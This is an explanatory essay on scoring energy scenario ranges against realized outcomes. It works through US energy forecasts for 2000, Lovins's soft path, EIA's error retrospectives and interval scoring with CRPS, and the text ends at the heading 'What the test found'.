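# Whether Realized Energy and Emissions Outcomes Fell Inside Past Scenario Ranges

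## What a scenario range claims, and how to check it against what happened

Energy scenarios are numerical accounts of how energy use, fuel production or emissions might develop over years or decades. Government agencies, oil companies and climate researchers publish them, usually several at a time, and utilities, investors and legislators use them when deciding what to build or regulate. In the 1950s, American analysts were already projecting the country's energy use in 2000. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has issued its Annual Energy Outlook for more than four decades. The International Energy Agency (IEA) has published its World Energy Outlook every year since 1998, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has drawn on four generations of emissions scenarios since 1990.

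Many of the years those publications cover have now passed, and the results are mixed. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, found that most long-range forecasts of US energy use from 1950 to 1980 were too high, and that forecasters underestimated the uncertainty. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, found that global carbon dioxide emissions since 1990 were close to the medium scenarios of each generation. Both findings depend on easily overlooked decisions about what to compare with what.

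### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is what its author expects to happen, while a projection is what a model produces under stated assumptions that its author need not believe. The usual assumption is that laws stay as they are. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, where they explain that energy outlooks leave future policy changes out of their central case, while a forecast allows for changes of every kind. They still treat the central case as a best estimate, partly because EIA does so when it calculates its own past errors.

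A scenario is a description of a possible future, usually with numbers, made without claiming that it will happen. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) uses the word more loosely. It sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target, so it includes predictions as one type. It acknowledges that early scenario writers such as Kahn and Wiener would have rejected that usage.

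Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen. Goal-seeking scenarios, which the IEA calls normative, start from a target and describe a route to it. In the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), two scenarios are exploratory. The Current Policies Scenario is based on enacted law, and the Stated Policies Scenario adds announced government intentions, discounted for practical obstacles. Two more are goal-seeking, one reaching net zero emissions by 2050 and the other bringing electricity and clean cooking to everyone. The IEA calls none of the four a forecast. The IPCC (2014) glossary similarly separates baseline scenarios, which are "counterfactual constructions" without further climate policy, from mitigation scenarios, which are built to meet a goal.

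An outlook normally has a reference case, which is the central projection, and several side cases that each change one or a few of its inputs. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) has ten side cases and a central projection based on the laws in force in December 2025. Two side cases set economic growth at 2.2% and 1.2% a year, against 1.7% in the central projection. In another two, shale well yields, undiscovered oil and gas resources in Alaska and offshore, and the pace of technical improvement are all 50% higher or all 50% lower. The rest change the cost of zero-carbon power or the demand from data centres, or remove particular emissions rules. EIA runs side cases as sensitivity tests, to show how its model responds when an input changes. Kaack and colleagues point out that no one assigns a probability to the outcome falling within the range of side cases. In the 2026 edition, EIA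 renames the reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" and tells readers not to regard it as the most likely case.

A scenario range runs from the lowest to the highest value that a set of scenarios gives for one variable in one year. Its width depends on which inputs the authors chose to vary. In the 2026 outlook, electric vehicles make up roughly 40% to 46% of American cars and light trucks in 2050 in the cases that keep the tailpipe standards for model years from 2027 on, and about 18% in the cases that drop them. The range is therefore about 18% to 46%, with no cases between about 18% and 40%, and most of its width comes from whether the standards are kept.

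A prediction interval is a range stated to contain the outcome with a given probability, say 80%. That statement is open to a test of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur: out of a hundred such intervals, about eighty should contain the outcome. A scenario range comes without a stated probability. What one can still measure is its coverage, the share of realized values that fall inside. A realized value inside the range is a hit, and one outside is a miss. Range-narrowing is the tendency of published ranges to be narrower than the spread of outcomes warrants. (Whether anyone should be scoring scenarios in this way is itself a matter of dispute.)

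### One outlook, six verdicts

An imaginary country used 100 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2010. That year, its energy agency published an outlook to 2025. The outlook's horizon, the time between publication and the year described, was fifteen years. The agency projected that the country would use 120 TWh in 2025 in the reference case, 130 with fast economic growth, 112 with slow growth, 123 with cheap gas and 117 with expensive gas. It also drew up a goal-seeking scenario, in which the country met a climate target and used 90 TWh. The country actually used 108 TWh in 2025.

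The outcome fell 4 TWh outside the range of the five exploratory cases. But other reasonable scoring choices give different results for the same outlook.

| What the scorer compares | Range in the outlook | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National use in 2025, exploratory cases | 112–130 TWh | 108 TWh | Miss |
| National use in 2025, goal-seeking scenario included | 90–130 TWh | 108 TWh | Hit |
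| National use in 2020, exploratory cases | 108–119 TWh | 110 TWh | Hit |
| Northern region in 2020 | 50–56 TWh | 60 TWh | Miss |
| Southern region in 2020 | 58–63 TWh | 50 TWh | Miss |
| National growth from 2010 to 2025, after a revision of the 2010 figure to 96 TWh | 12–30% | 12.5% | Hit |

The second row, goal-seeking scenarios, is the easiest to misuse. A goal-seeking scenario shows what would follow if governments pursued the goal. If they did not, its numbers are not evidence that its authors foresaw what happened. Including one can widen a range a great deal. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that in the World Energy Outlook 2026, electricity supplies 28% of final energy in 2035 under current policies, 29% under stated policies and 35% on the net-zero pathway. The two exploratory scenarios span one percentage point, and adding the goal-seeking one widens the range to seven. Pedersen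 and colleagues left the newest generation's mitigation scenarios out of their comparison, in part because the two preceding generations assumed no climate policies beyond those already adopted. Leaving such scenarios out seems the right default, as long as the scorer discloses it.

Even when every scenario is exploratory, the result of a check can depend on which scenarios are counted. Craig and colleagues show that actual US energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the forecasts collected in a Department of Energy review. A scenario by the energy analyst Amory Lovins, which the review did not include, was an exception to the general overestimate. Anyone checking the range has to decide whether it covers only the forecasts in the review or everything in print at the time.

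The choice of year matters because growth is uneven, and a check during a boom gives a different impression from one after it. Pedersen and colleagues divide recent emissions history into two periods of slower growth, 1992 to 1998 and 2013 to 2020, with a long period of fast growth between them. Scenario models are not built to reproduce such swings, and many scenarios report values only every five, ten or twenty-five years, so a long comparison is fairer than a short one.

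The regional rows show how errors can cancel. The imaginary north used more than any case projected and the south used less, but the national total still fell inside the range. Something similar happened with emissions. The global total followed a medium path, while emissions from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, resembled the rapid-growth scenarios and emissions from countries inside it resembled the sustainability scenarios. Scoring by region is also complicated by changes in how regions are defined. "OECD" covers 24 countries in one scenario generation and 44 countries or territories in another, so Pedersen and colleagues had to recalculate the historical record to fit each definition.

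The last row combines two choices, level against growth rate and old data against new. The country's statisticians discovered that they had overcounted in 2010. The agency had started its cases from that inflated figure, so its levels were too high, though its growth rates were about right at the low end. Starting values also differ within and between the scenario databases, which is why Pedersen and colleagues score growth rates for economic and energy variables. The definition of a variable can also change after a projection is made. The IEA changed its accounting of primary energy (energy as first extracted or captured, before conversion to electricity or fuel) in 2005, and the team multiplied the nuclear figures in the newest scenarios by 1/0.33, or about three, to make them comparable with the IEA's record. Without that step, the comparison would have shown a large error in nuclear energy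 that came entirely from the difference in accounting. However, a range can be right about growth and still give a planner the wrong number of power stations if its starting point was wrong.

### How often luck alone produces a miss

Even a good set of scenarios will miss sometimes, and a small set will miss often. Suppose that N scenarios and the outcome are exchangeable draws, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 values from lowest to highest is equally likely, and that there are no ties. The outcome then takes each rank with probability 1/(N + 1), and it lies outside the range only if it ranks lowest or highest:

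P(miss) = 1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 1) = 2/(N + 1).

For 6 scenarios, this chance of a miss is 2/7, or 29%, and for 40 it is 2/41, or 5%. The imaginary agency had five exploratory cases, so it had a one-in-three chance of a miss even if the cases reflected the real uncertainty perfectly. Meteorologists use the same formula for ensembles, which are sets of model runs from slightly different starting conditions. *Predicting outliers in ensemble forecasts* (2011) gives the same base rate and adds that operational ensembles often miss more frequently than this rate implies.

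Energy scenarios are much further from random draws than weather runs are. The cases in one outlook usually share a model, a starting year and a set of laws, so an error in any of these moves all the cases together. Adding cases helps little if they differ in ways that are irrelevant to the variable being checked. EIA's 2026 outlook has eleven cases, which would put the baseline at 17%, but they use only three paths for economic growth because the outside firm that supplies the economic model developed only three. Nine of the eleven cases start from the central path. For GDP, the outlook is therefore closer to a set of three, with a baseline of 50%. The highest path, 2.2% a year, only equals average US growth from 2000 to 2025. EIA says it is working on cases with much higher and lower growth.

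Selection can also widen a range. Authors who want a high case and a low case choose inputs to spread the results, and a deliberately extreme pair can cover more than two random draws would. The published scenarios may also be a few representatives of a larger number, as with the "marker" scenarios in the climate literature. So 2/(N + 1) helps in judging how surprising a result is, but matching it does not prove that a set of scenarios is sound.

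The direction of the misses can also reveal bias. Under exchangeability, misses fall above and below the range equally often. The probability that ten independent misses would all fall on the same side is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%, so a long one-sided run points to a bias that the scenarios share. Meteorologists check for this with a rank histogram, which counts how often the outcome falls at each position among the sorted ensemble members. A sloped histogram suggests bias, and a U shape, with many outcomes at both ends, usually means too little spread. However, *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* cautions that these shapes can mislead and that unreliable ensembles can also produce a flat histogram.

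Independence is hard to achieve with energy data. A country that used less electricity in 2023 than every scenario projected will very probably do so again in 2024, and those two misses are nearly the same miss counted twice. Successive editions of the same outlook overlap in a similar way. A table of several hundred comparisons may therefore contain only a handful of independent tests.

### Several variables at once

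Readers seldom use a scenario for one number. A utility may need demand, gas prices, the cost of solar panels and the state of the law all at once, and the ranges can perform well individually but poorly in combination. If ten variables are independent and each range contains the outcome 80% of the time, all ten ranges contain their outcomes only about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). For all ten to do so 80% of the time, each range would have to contain its outcome about 98% of the time.

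Actual energy variables are not independent. Income, electricity use and emissions tend to rise together, which raises the joint figure above 11%. If all ten variables always fell inside or outside their ranges together, it would reach 80%. Finding where a given outlook sits between those values requires data on joint outcomes, not just coverage figures for single variables.

Several outcomes can all fall inside their ranges even though no single scenario described that combination. The top and bottom of a range may come from different scenarios, and the lines that Kaack and colleagues draw through the highest and lowest values in each year do not correspond to any particular case. Suppose the economy grows fast and electricity use is low. Both values may lie inside their ranges even if every fast-growth case had high electricity use. Scoring each range separately does not detect this mismatch,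 which is a failure for anyone who used the scenarios to rehearse decisions.

### Width and information

An agency can avoid misses by giving a very wide range. If the imaginary agency had given a range of 0 to 1,000 TWh, it would have been right for 2025 and every other year, but the range would have been useless. Statisticians call the narrowness of a stated distribution its sharpness. Kaack and colleagues follow the approach of preferring the sharper of two forecasts, provided that both are calibrated. They compare forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, a single number that reflects both sharpness and calibration. Scenario ranges have no probabilities, so their calibration can't be tested this way, and a tally of their hits and misses needs to include the widths of the ranges.

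Each new power station in the imaginary country supplies 10 TWh a year. The agency's published range of 112 to 130 TWh implied that the country would need two or three new stations by 2025, while a rival outlook with a range of 100 to 140 TWh would have implied anything from none to four. Demand rose by 8 TWh, so one station was enough. The outcome fell inside the rival's range and outside the agency's, but the rival's range would have given planners very little help in deciding how many stations to order. A planner who relied on the agency's range would have built one or two too many.

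A reasonable width for a range depends on the horizon, since errors grow with the time between publication and the year projected. A span of 18 TWh around a reference value of 120 TWh would be wide for the following year, but for fifteen years ahead it covers only annual growth rates between about 0.8% and 1.8% for the country.

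## US energy use in 2000 against the forecasts of 1950 to 1980

Many American forecasters of the 1970s ended their projections in 2000 because it was a round number, so dozens of them can now be checked against that one year. Babcock, Siegel and Swanson (1978) compiled these forecasts in *Energy demands 1972 to 2000* for the solar division of the US Department of Energy. A generation later, Craig and colleagues redrew the compilation's graph in simplified form and added the country's actual primary energy use.

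The outcome was at the very bottom of the forecasts' wide range. How lopsided this result is matters more than whether the outcome counts as just inside or just outside the range. If the 36 forecasts and the outcome had been exchangeable draws, the outcome would have had about a 1 in 37 chance of ranking lowest. But the forecasters all had the same postwar decades to learn from, so their errors were hardly independent.

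The evidence is thinner for the earlier part of the period. Craig and colleagues state their conclusion for forecasts made between 1950 and 1980, but the forecasts on the graph date from the 1970s, and the earliest ones they discuss individually are from the early 1960s. They chose those cases to illustrate different forecasting methods, not as a random sample.

Craig and colleagues give actual use in 2000 as 103 exajoules (EJ, or 10^18 joules) in their text but 105 EJ in the caption to the graph. Berkeley Lab, where two of the three authors worked, gives 105 EJ in its summary, *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002). The two figures differ by about 2%, far less than the errors in the forecasts.

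### The individual forecasts

Four of the forecasts show how large those errors were. Resources for the Future (RFF), a research institute, published the oldest in 1963 as part of a study of the country's needs for all major resources up to 2000. Dupree and West produced the last official government forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, for the Department of the Interior, and Dupree revised it with another colleague in 1975. The economists Hudson and Jorgenson made the fourth at the end of the 1970s.

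| Forecast | Published | Horizon | Projected use in 2000 | Excess over 103 EJ | Excess over 105 EJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFF, medium projection | 1963 | 37 years | 141 EJ | 37% | 34% |
| Dupree and West | 1972 | 28 years | 201 EJ | 95% | 91% |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 25 years | 172 EJ | 67% | 64% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 21 years | 168 EJ | 63% | 60% |

(Craig and colleagues date the last forecast to 1979 but also place it in the Department of Energy's compilation, which carries the date May 1978. An earlier version may have been the one compiled, in which case the horizon was slightly longer.)

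The forecast with the longest horizon came closest, although errors normally grow with the horizon. Dupree and West assumed that energy use would grow by 3.6% a year, about the rate of the preceding two decades, and so double roughly every twenty years. Their forecast of 201 EJ for 2000 implies use of about 75 EJ in 1972. Reaching the actual 103 EJ took growth of only a little over 1% a year. The difference of about two and a half percentage points is easy to overlook in a single year's figures, but over 28 years it made the forecast nearly twice the actual use.

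The 1975 revision is perhaps more informative, because Dupree made it after the embargo. He allowed for higher prices and new government policies, which lowered the forecast by 29 EJ, less than a third of the original excess of 98 EJ.

RFF's team used a different method to reach 141 EJ. They combined economic data, trends for particular uses of energy and their own judgment, and projected steady growth that was slower than the growth that followed in the 1960s. Actual use therefore exceeded the projection at first. Growth in actual use slowed sharply after the embargo, and by 1980 the projection was almost exactly right. But the projection kept rising at the same pace while actual use fell behind, and by 2000 it was more than a third too high.

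Hans Landsberg, the study's lead author, explained these cancelling errors in a 1985 retrospective and concluded that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing". Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, rank his retrospective among the best and complain that forecasters rarely write such reviews of their own work. Craig and colleagues quote only the study's medium projection for 2000, so their comparison does not show whether the outcome fell within the study's full range.

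Electricity forecasts had a similar problem. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr observed that the share of primary energy used to generate electricity had grown by 2.6% a year for decades. Extending that trend gave a share of 50% by the end of the century, but the actual share was 33%. The trend could not have continued indefinitely, because the share would have passed 100% in about 2027. Starr's method left out prices and costs. Projections like his, together with optimistic estimates of what nuclear plants would cost, led to huge overestimates of the number of power stations the country would need. Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 projection by the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then responsible for nuclear power, as designed to sell reactors.

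### How energy use came apart from economic output

Energy use is the product of economic output and the energy used per unit of output, which energy economists call energy intensity:

energy use = output × energy intensity.

For several decades before 1973, American energy use rose in step with economic output. Many forecasters expected this to continue and based their energy projections on expected economic growth. In a lecture transcribed in Brookings' *40 Years Later* (2016), Amory Lovins recalled that in 1975 government and industry almost unanimously believed that the energy needed to produce a dollar of GDP could not fall.

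The Rocky Mountain Institute, which Lovins co-founded, estimates that by 2000 the fall in US energy intensity since 1975 was meeting 40% of the country's energy needs (RMI, 2017). If the remaining 60% took 103 EJ, the economy of 2000 would have used about 172 EJ at the 1975 intensity. That matches Dupree's revised figure and is close to Hudson and Jorgenson's. The exact match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that the fall in intensity was large enough to account for errors of this size.

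Dupree and West made a larger error, overshooting by 98 exajoules. By the same arithmetic, about 69 of those would come from holding energy intensity constant, and the other 29 from expecting a bigger economy than the country had in 2000. The split is rough because they wrote three years before RMI's starting point. Craig and colleagues note the same two causes in another of Starr's projections, which failed both because the economy slowed and because energy use stopped following it.

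The change began with the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979. Higher prices gave factories, small businesses and households a reason to buy equipment that used less energy. Congress also passed fuel-economy standards for cars in 1975. After they took effect in 1978, the oil used per dollar of GDP fell by an average of 5.2% a year, according to Lovins. Oil prices collapsed in 1985 and 1986, and the fuel economy of new cars and light trucks got worse for most of the next two decades. But energy use across the whole economy did not return to its old relationship with output.

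Craig and colleagues attribute the break mainly to efficiency. For the longer period from 1975 to 2015, Lovins attributes about two-thirds of the saving to technical efficiency and one-third to structural change, a shift in what the economy produces. A forecaster in the 1970s would have needed to anticipate some of both the efficiency gains and the structural change.

Some analysts did anticipate part of the slowdown. In the late 1970s, the California Energy Commission examined what people were using electricity for and what might end the growth in demand, instead of simply extending the past trend. Air conditioners had been spreading through the Sacramento valley since the 1960s, and by then nearly every household had one, so new owners could add little further demand. The commission correctly concluded that growth in electricity use would slow. The state's total electricity use for home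 air conditioning changed little between 1975 and 1999. Craig and colleagues add that the argument could have failed if people had built larger houses or kept them cooler.

### Why the models needed the wrong prices

Hudson and Jorgenson made their forecast with an econometric model, which is a set of relationships estimated statistically from past data. They assumed a crude oil price of about $25 a barrel and an electricity price of about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, both in 2000 dollars. Actual prices in 2000 were about the same, so the price assumptions don't explain why the forecast was more than 60% too high, measured against the lower figure for actual use. Craig and colleagues don't report what economic growth the forecast assumed, so that assumption may explain some of the error.

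Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner, whose work Craig and colleagues summarize, ran the test in reverse. They calculated what prices would have made 1980 forecasts of this type match actual energy use, and found that prices would have had to be several times higher than they were.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose that

E = A × Y^a × P^(−e),

where E is energy use, Y is output and P is the price of energy. The exponent a describes how energy use responds to output, and e is the price elasticity, roughly the percentage fall in energy use when the price rises by 1%. A stands for everything else, including the efficiency of the country's cars, buildings and machines. If A and Y stay fixed, bringing energy use down from 168 to 103 EJ means multiplying the price by (168/103)^(1/e). With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to be about 2.7 times as high, and with an elasticity of 0.3 about 5 times.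 (These elasticities are only for illustration, and real models have many sectors and fuels.)

In the real economy, A fell. Engineers designed better refrigerators and engines, and regulators required some of them, so people used less energy at a given price. A model that holds A constant, or lets it drift at a preset rate, needs higher prices to produce the savings that actually came from technology. Sanstad and his co-authors blame the models' inability to represent endogenous technological change, meaning innovation that responds to prices and policies. That seems to me the most convincing explanation available, although the price test alone shows only that the models were missing something, not what it was.

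The historical data were a further problem. Craig and colleagues doubt that elasticities estimated from short periods of falling prices can describe a long period of rising ones. Their doubt is reasonable, because a family that insulates its house when heating oil becomes expensive does not remove the insulation when oil gets cheap again.

Other forecasters left out prices. Wood and Hausman (1975) reviewed the projections behind the research plan of the Energy Research and Development Administration, a predecessor of the Department of Energy. They found that its supply and demand forecasts did not depend on future energy prices, so assuming higher prices would not have brought those forecasts down to the actual outcome. More elaborate statistics did not reliably improve forecasts either. In a study of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, which Craig and colleagues cite, econometric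 methods did no better than extending trends and using judgment.

### Lovins's soft path

Lovins published the best-known exception in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976. His article compared two paths for US energy use through 2025. On the hard path, which he based on official forecasts, the country kept using more energy and built large coal and nuclear plants to supply it. On the soft path, the economy grew as much, but the country used energy much more efficiently and gradually moved to renewable sources.

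Craig and colleagues describe the soft path as impressionistic, though based on many engineering and economic calculations, and find that its total for 2000 was almost exactly right. In the Brookings lecture, Lovins put that total 4.0% above actual use, or 0.8% after adjusting for actual economic growth. He also called the soft path the only published view from the mid-1970s that proved accurate. That slightly overstates the case, because actual use was at the bottom edge of the Department of Energy's collection of forecasts, so at least one of those must also have been close.

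The soft path projected the right total for 2000 but the wrong trend. It had energy use falling by the end of the century, whereas actual use rose by 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2000, from 87 to 103 EJ. As with RFF's projection in 1980, the choice of year makes the projection look more accurate than it was.

The mix of fuels was much further off. Craig and colleagues print percentage shares for the soft path and for actual supply in 2000, but the first set adds up to 75% and the second to 114%, so neither can be correct as printed. Other sources still show the direction of the errors. Penn State's *'Soft' and 'Hard' Energy Paths*, a course page, describes a chart in which coal, oil and gas decline and soft technologies rise sharply after 2000. Lovins said in 2016 that renewables took off only from about 2010, some 35 years later than he had envisioned, and that oil use stayed much higher than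 on his path. He came closer on coal, expecting mining to peak at about twice its 1975 level, and it peaked at 2.18 times. His original graph left out nuclear power and hydropower, which he considered small and fairly constant.

Lovins attributes most of these differences to policy. The soft path assumed strong government support for renewables, and he says federal policy was largely hostile to them for 32 of the following 40 years. From 1978 to 1987, the government barred power plants from using natural gas, which experts believed was scarce, and promoted coal instead. Congress let the fuel-economy standards stagnate. He is defending his own work, so the explanation deserves some caution, but he also admits that he, like most people at the time, didn't realize how much natural gas the country had.

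The soft path was about right on how much energy the country would use in 2000 but badly wrong on where it would come from. Lovins says the scenario described what he thought possible and plausible, and was explicitly not a forecast. He was also arguing for it, which makes it partly a goal-seeking scenario, and the country did not adopt the policies it called for. The match in total energy use is therefore weak evidence that he foresaw what would happen. It is better evidence for his narrower claim that the American economy could grow while using far less energy than official forecasts projected it would need.

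Many of Lovins's contemporaries thought the narrower claim was wrong too. Craig and colleagues recount that Greenberger and colleagues surveyed nearly 200 energy experts for a 1983 book, asking them to grade the period's major energy studies from A to E. Experts who favoured renewables and conservation gave the soft path an A− for analytical strength, while those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave it an E. The Department of Energy's compilation left out the soft path, though Lovins's article had been published more than a year earlier.

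## The Annual Energy Outlook: side cases against past errors

Most people who forecast energy use in 2000 made only one or two forecasts each, too few to learn much from. EIA, by contrast, has projected much the same quantities almost every year since the early 1980s, so researchers can compare dozens of its old projections with outcomes. They can also test whether the uncertainty in a new outlook is better expressed by the range of its side cases or by the size of the agency's past errors. Kaack and colleagues did this for the outlooks of 2003 to 2014 and found that past errors were clearly better.

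### How EIA builds an outlook

EIA uses the National Energy Modeling System, a set of linked modules that each represent a fuel supply, a conversion sector such as power generation, or a group of energy users. Two of the most influential inputs come from outside the model. According to EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), EIA buys its economic projections from a vendor and develops its oil price paths in a separate analysis each year. For the 2026 edition, EIA fed the energy results back into the vendor's economic model and repeated the exchange until the two models converged.

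The reference case assumes current law, so a tax credit expires on its scheduled date in the model, even if Congress has extended it several times before. For the side cases, EIA varies inputs that are both uncertain and influential. In the 2026 edition, the high-cost case for zero-carbon plants holds their capital cost at its 2025 level until 2050, and the low-cost case lowers it to 40% below the central projection by 2050. That edition omits one of the usual pairs, high and low oil prices, although EIA had to assume a central 2050 price of $87 a barrel for Brent, the international benchmark crude.

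Changing only one or a few inputs in each side case makes the results easy to interpret. But as Kaack and colleagues point out, the cases differ less from the reference case than they would if several inputs changed together. Suppose fast growth, cheap fuel and cheap appliances would each raise a country's energy use by 4%. With a separate case for each, the top of the range is 4% above the reference case. If all three happened at once, energy use would be about 12% higher.

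The range for a single input can also be too narrow. EIA's comparison of assumed and actual economic growth shows that every outlook from 2003 to 2007 overestimated average growth through 2021 by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points a year. The high and low growth cases in the 2026 edition are half a percentage point above and below the central projection.

The width of the range also varies with the publishing schedule. At the time of the 2022 review, EIA ran many side cases in even years and fewer in odd years. Kaack and colleagues found that the width varied greatly between editions and was somewhat correlated with the number of cases. A range can therefore narrow from one year to the next even if no one has become more certain about the future.

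### EIA's own record of its errors

EIA reviews its old projections in a series of retrospectives. The 2022 edition compares only reference cases published since 1994 with outcomes up to 2021. For each quantity, it gives the average absolute percentage error and the share of projections that were too high. Prices in the table are in constant dollars.

| Quantity | Average absolute error | Projections that were too high |
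|---|---|---|
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81.3% |
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 70.5% |
| Natural gas consumption | 8.9% | 54.8% |
| Petroleum consumption | 10.5% | 72.5% |
| Coal consumption | 36.0% | 79.8% |
| Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions | 14.6% | 79.8% |
| Energy use per dollar of GDP | 11.7% | 96.2% |
| Electricity price | 9.8% | 31.6% |
| Coal price for power plants | 20.5% | 42.2% |
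| Price of imported crude oil | 45.6% | 32.8% |
| Natural gas price for power plants | 46.9% | 57.8% |

These averages mix projections for the year of publication with projections for more than twenty years ahead, so they do not measure the error at any particular horizon. They show that fuel prices are much harder to project than consumption, which EIA says changes slowly because cars, appliances and industrial equipment are expensive and last a long time. The largest error in the full table, 487.5% for net petroleum imports, is partly an artefact of dividing by an actual value near zero, which turns even a modest error into a very large percentage. Net imports passed through zero when the United States became a net exporter of petroleum.

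Projections of energy use per dollar of GDP were too high 96% of the time. EIA attributes this to the design of the reference case, which leaves out new laws that tend to reduce energy intensity. But the forecasters of the 1970s made the same mistake without being required to leave out new laws, so the design is probably only part of the explanation.

Errors in the parts of a total can also cancel. For 2006 to 2021, EIA's projections of coal-fired generation were off by an average of 513 terawatt-hours (TWh), and 98% of them were too high. Projections for gas, wind and solar were off by 281, 74 and 38 TWh, and most were too low. Together, those three errors total 393 TWh and offset roughly three-quarters of the coal error. (One sentence in the review describes the gas projections as too high, but its table shows only 8% of them above the outcome.) Projected generation has to meet projected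 demand, so overestimating coal power means underestimating other sources. The average error in projected electricity sales was 7.4%, which does not reflect how far off the projected mix of fuels was.

Errors cancelled much less between the four groups of energy users, because the projections for all four were too high more often than too low. The average errors were 7.0% for homes, 7.2% for commercial buildings, 11.2% for industry and 11.6% for transport. The error for total energy was 9.2%, about the average of the four.

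The next edition, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), replaces the table of errors with charts and a data file covering most cases since 2005. It also compares outcomes with some side cases, which earlier editions left out. Coal consumption and production fell faster than in the reference case and most of the alternatives. Many high-growth cases were even further from the outcome than the reference case, because a bigger economy used more coal in the model. In some years, natural gas production exceeded even the projection in the case with abundant resources. Oil outcomes generally fell between the high and low supply cases. EIA does not calculate how often outcomes stayed inside the full range.

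EIA notes that prices in the side cases are generally close to those in the reference case until 2030 and differ more in the long term. But fuel prices can change a great deal within a few years, so the near-term price ranges are likely to be far too narrow.

### Building an interval from past errors

Most earlier studies of EIA's record measured the average error and its direction. Kaack and colleagues cite Winebrake and Sakva's 2006 evaluation of forecasts from 1982 to 2003. They also cite Shlyakhter and colleagues, who in 1994 criticized the agency for not treating uncertainty and used its past errors to put a probability distribution around new projections, but did not check whether the resulting intervals were calibrated. Kaack and colleagues set out to check calibration with more data and several competing methods.

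They collected reference-case projections of 18 quantities from the 1982 to 2016 outlooks. The quantities include the production, consumption and prices of oil, gas and coal, the price and sales of electricity, total energy use, and energy use in homes, commercial buildings and transport. Oil, gas and coal prices each appear twice, in nominal and constant dollars, so the 18 quantities cover 15 subjects. They left out industrial energy use because EIA had changed its definition in a way they could not correct for.

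For most quantities, the error is the projection divided by the outcome, minus one:

ε = ŷ/y − 1,

where ŷ is the projection and y the outcome. For prices the team used the logarithm, ln(ŷ/y). A projection of twice the actual price has a relative error of +100% and a projection of half the price has one of −50%, but in logarithms the two errors are the same size, 0.69.

The team then grouped the errors by horizon, so that errors made five years ahead inform only new projections five years ahead. It counts horizons from the year before publication, the last year for which an outlook has near-complete data, so each horizon is one year longer than the time from publication to the projected year. There are four ways to turn the grouped errors into a distribution around a new reference case.

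1. Use the past errors exactly as they are. If past projections were usually too high, the middle of the new distribution will be below the reference case. Williams and Goodman published this method in 1971.
2. Use the same errors, but shift them so that their median is zero and the distribution has its middle at the reference case.
3. Draw a normal distribution around the reference case, with the standard deviation of the past errors.
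4. Draw a normal distribution around the reference case, with a standard deviation taken from how much the quantity itself has changed over periods of the same length. This needs no old projections at all, so it suits subjects with a short forecasting record, AI among them.

The third method is the easiest to apply by hand. Kaack and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.080 for electricity sales at a horizon of ten years. If EIA projects sales of 4,000 TWh, the one-standard-deviation interval runs from 4,000/1.08 to 4,000/0.92, or about 3,700 to 4,350 TWh, and should contain the outcome about 68% of the time. For the oil price in constant dollars, the standard deviation of the logarithmic errors is 0.865, so the same interval around a projected price of $80 runs from about $34 to $190. That is too wide to be of much use for choosing between investments, but it accurately reflects how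 well the agency has projected oil prices in the past.

The team trained the methods on 1985 to 2002 and tested them on the outlooks of 2003 to 2014. They left out the 2009 edition because EIA updated its reference case that year without updating the side cases. They compared the remaining eleven outlooks with outcomes through 2015.

### Scoring the intervals

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, compares a whole distribution with a single outcome:

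CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx.

F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to values up to x. The second term is 0 for values below the outcome y and 1 from y upwards, which is what a perfect forecast would have given. The score adds up the squared gap between the two, so lower is better. For a single-number forecast, the score equals the absolute error.

The imaginary country from the first section can serve as an example. Its agency had a reference case of 120 TWh and side cases from 112 to 130 TWh, and the outcome was 108 TWh. Kaack and colleagues simplify EIA's cases in the same way, to the reference case and the highest and lowest values, with a probability of one-third each. The calculation then has three parts:

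- From 108 to 112, the forecast gives a cumulative probability of 0 where it should be 1. The squared gap is 1 and the width is 4, which contributes 4.
- From 112 to 120, the cumulative probability is 1/3. The squared gap is 4/9 and the width is 8, which contributes 3.6.
- From 120 to 130, the cumulative probability is 2/3. The squared gap is 1/9 and the width is 10, which contributes 1.1.

The total is 8.7 TWh. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral works out as

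CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If the agency's past errors at this horizon had a standard deviation of 10 TWh, the score would be 7.5.

| Forecast for the imaginary country | CRPS |
|---|---|
| Reference case alone, 120 TWh | 12.0 |
| Reference case with highest and lowest cases | 8.7 |
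| Normal distribution, standard deviation 10 TWh | 7.5 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 40 TWh | 10.8 |

The last row shows that the score gets worse when a distribution is too wide. With a standard deviation of 40 TWh, the outcome is well within the distribution, but the score is worse than for the three cases, which missed the outcome altogether.

A single outcome could favour any method by luck, so the team averaged the scores over all the test outlooks at each horizon. They then divided each average by the score of the side cases and averaged the results over horizons of two to nine years.

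### What the test found

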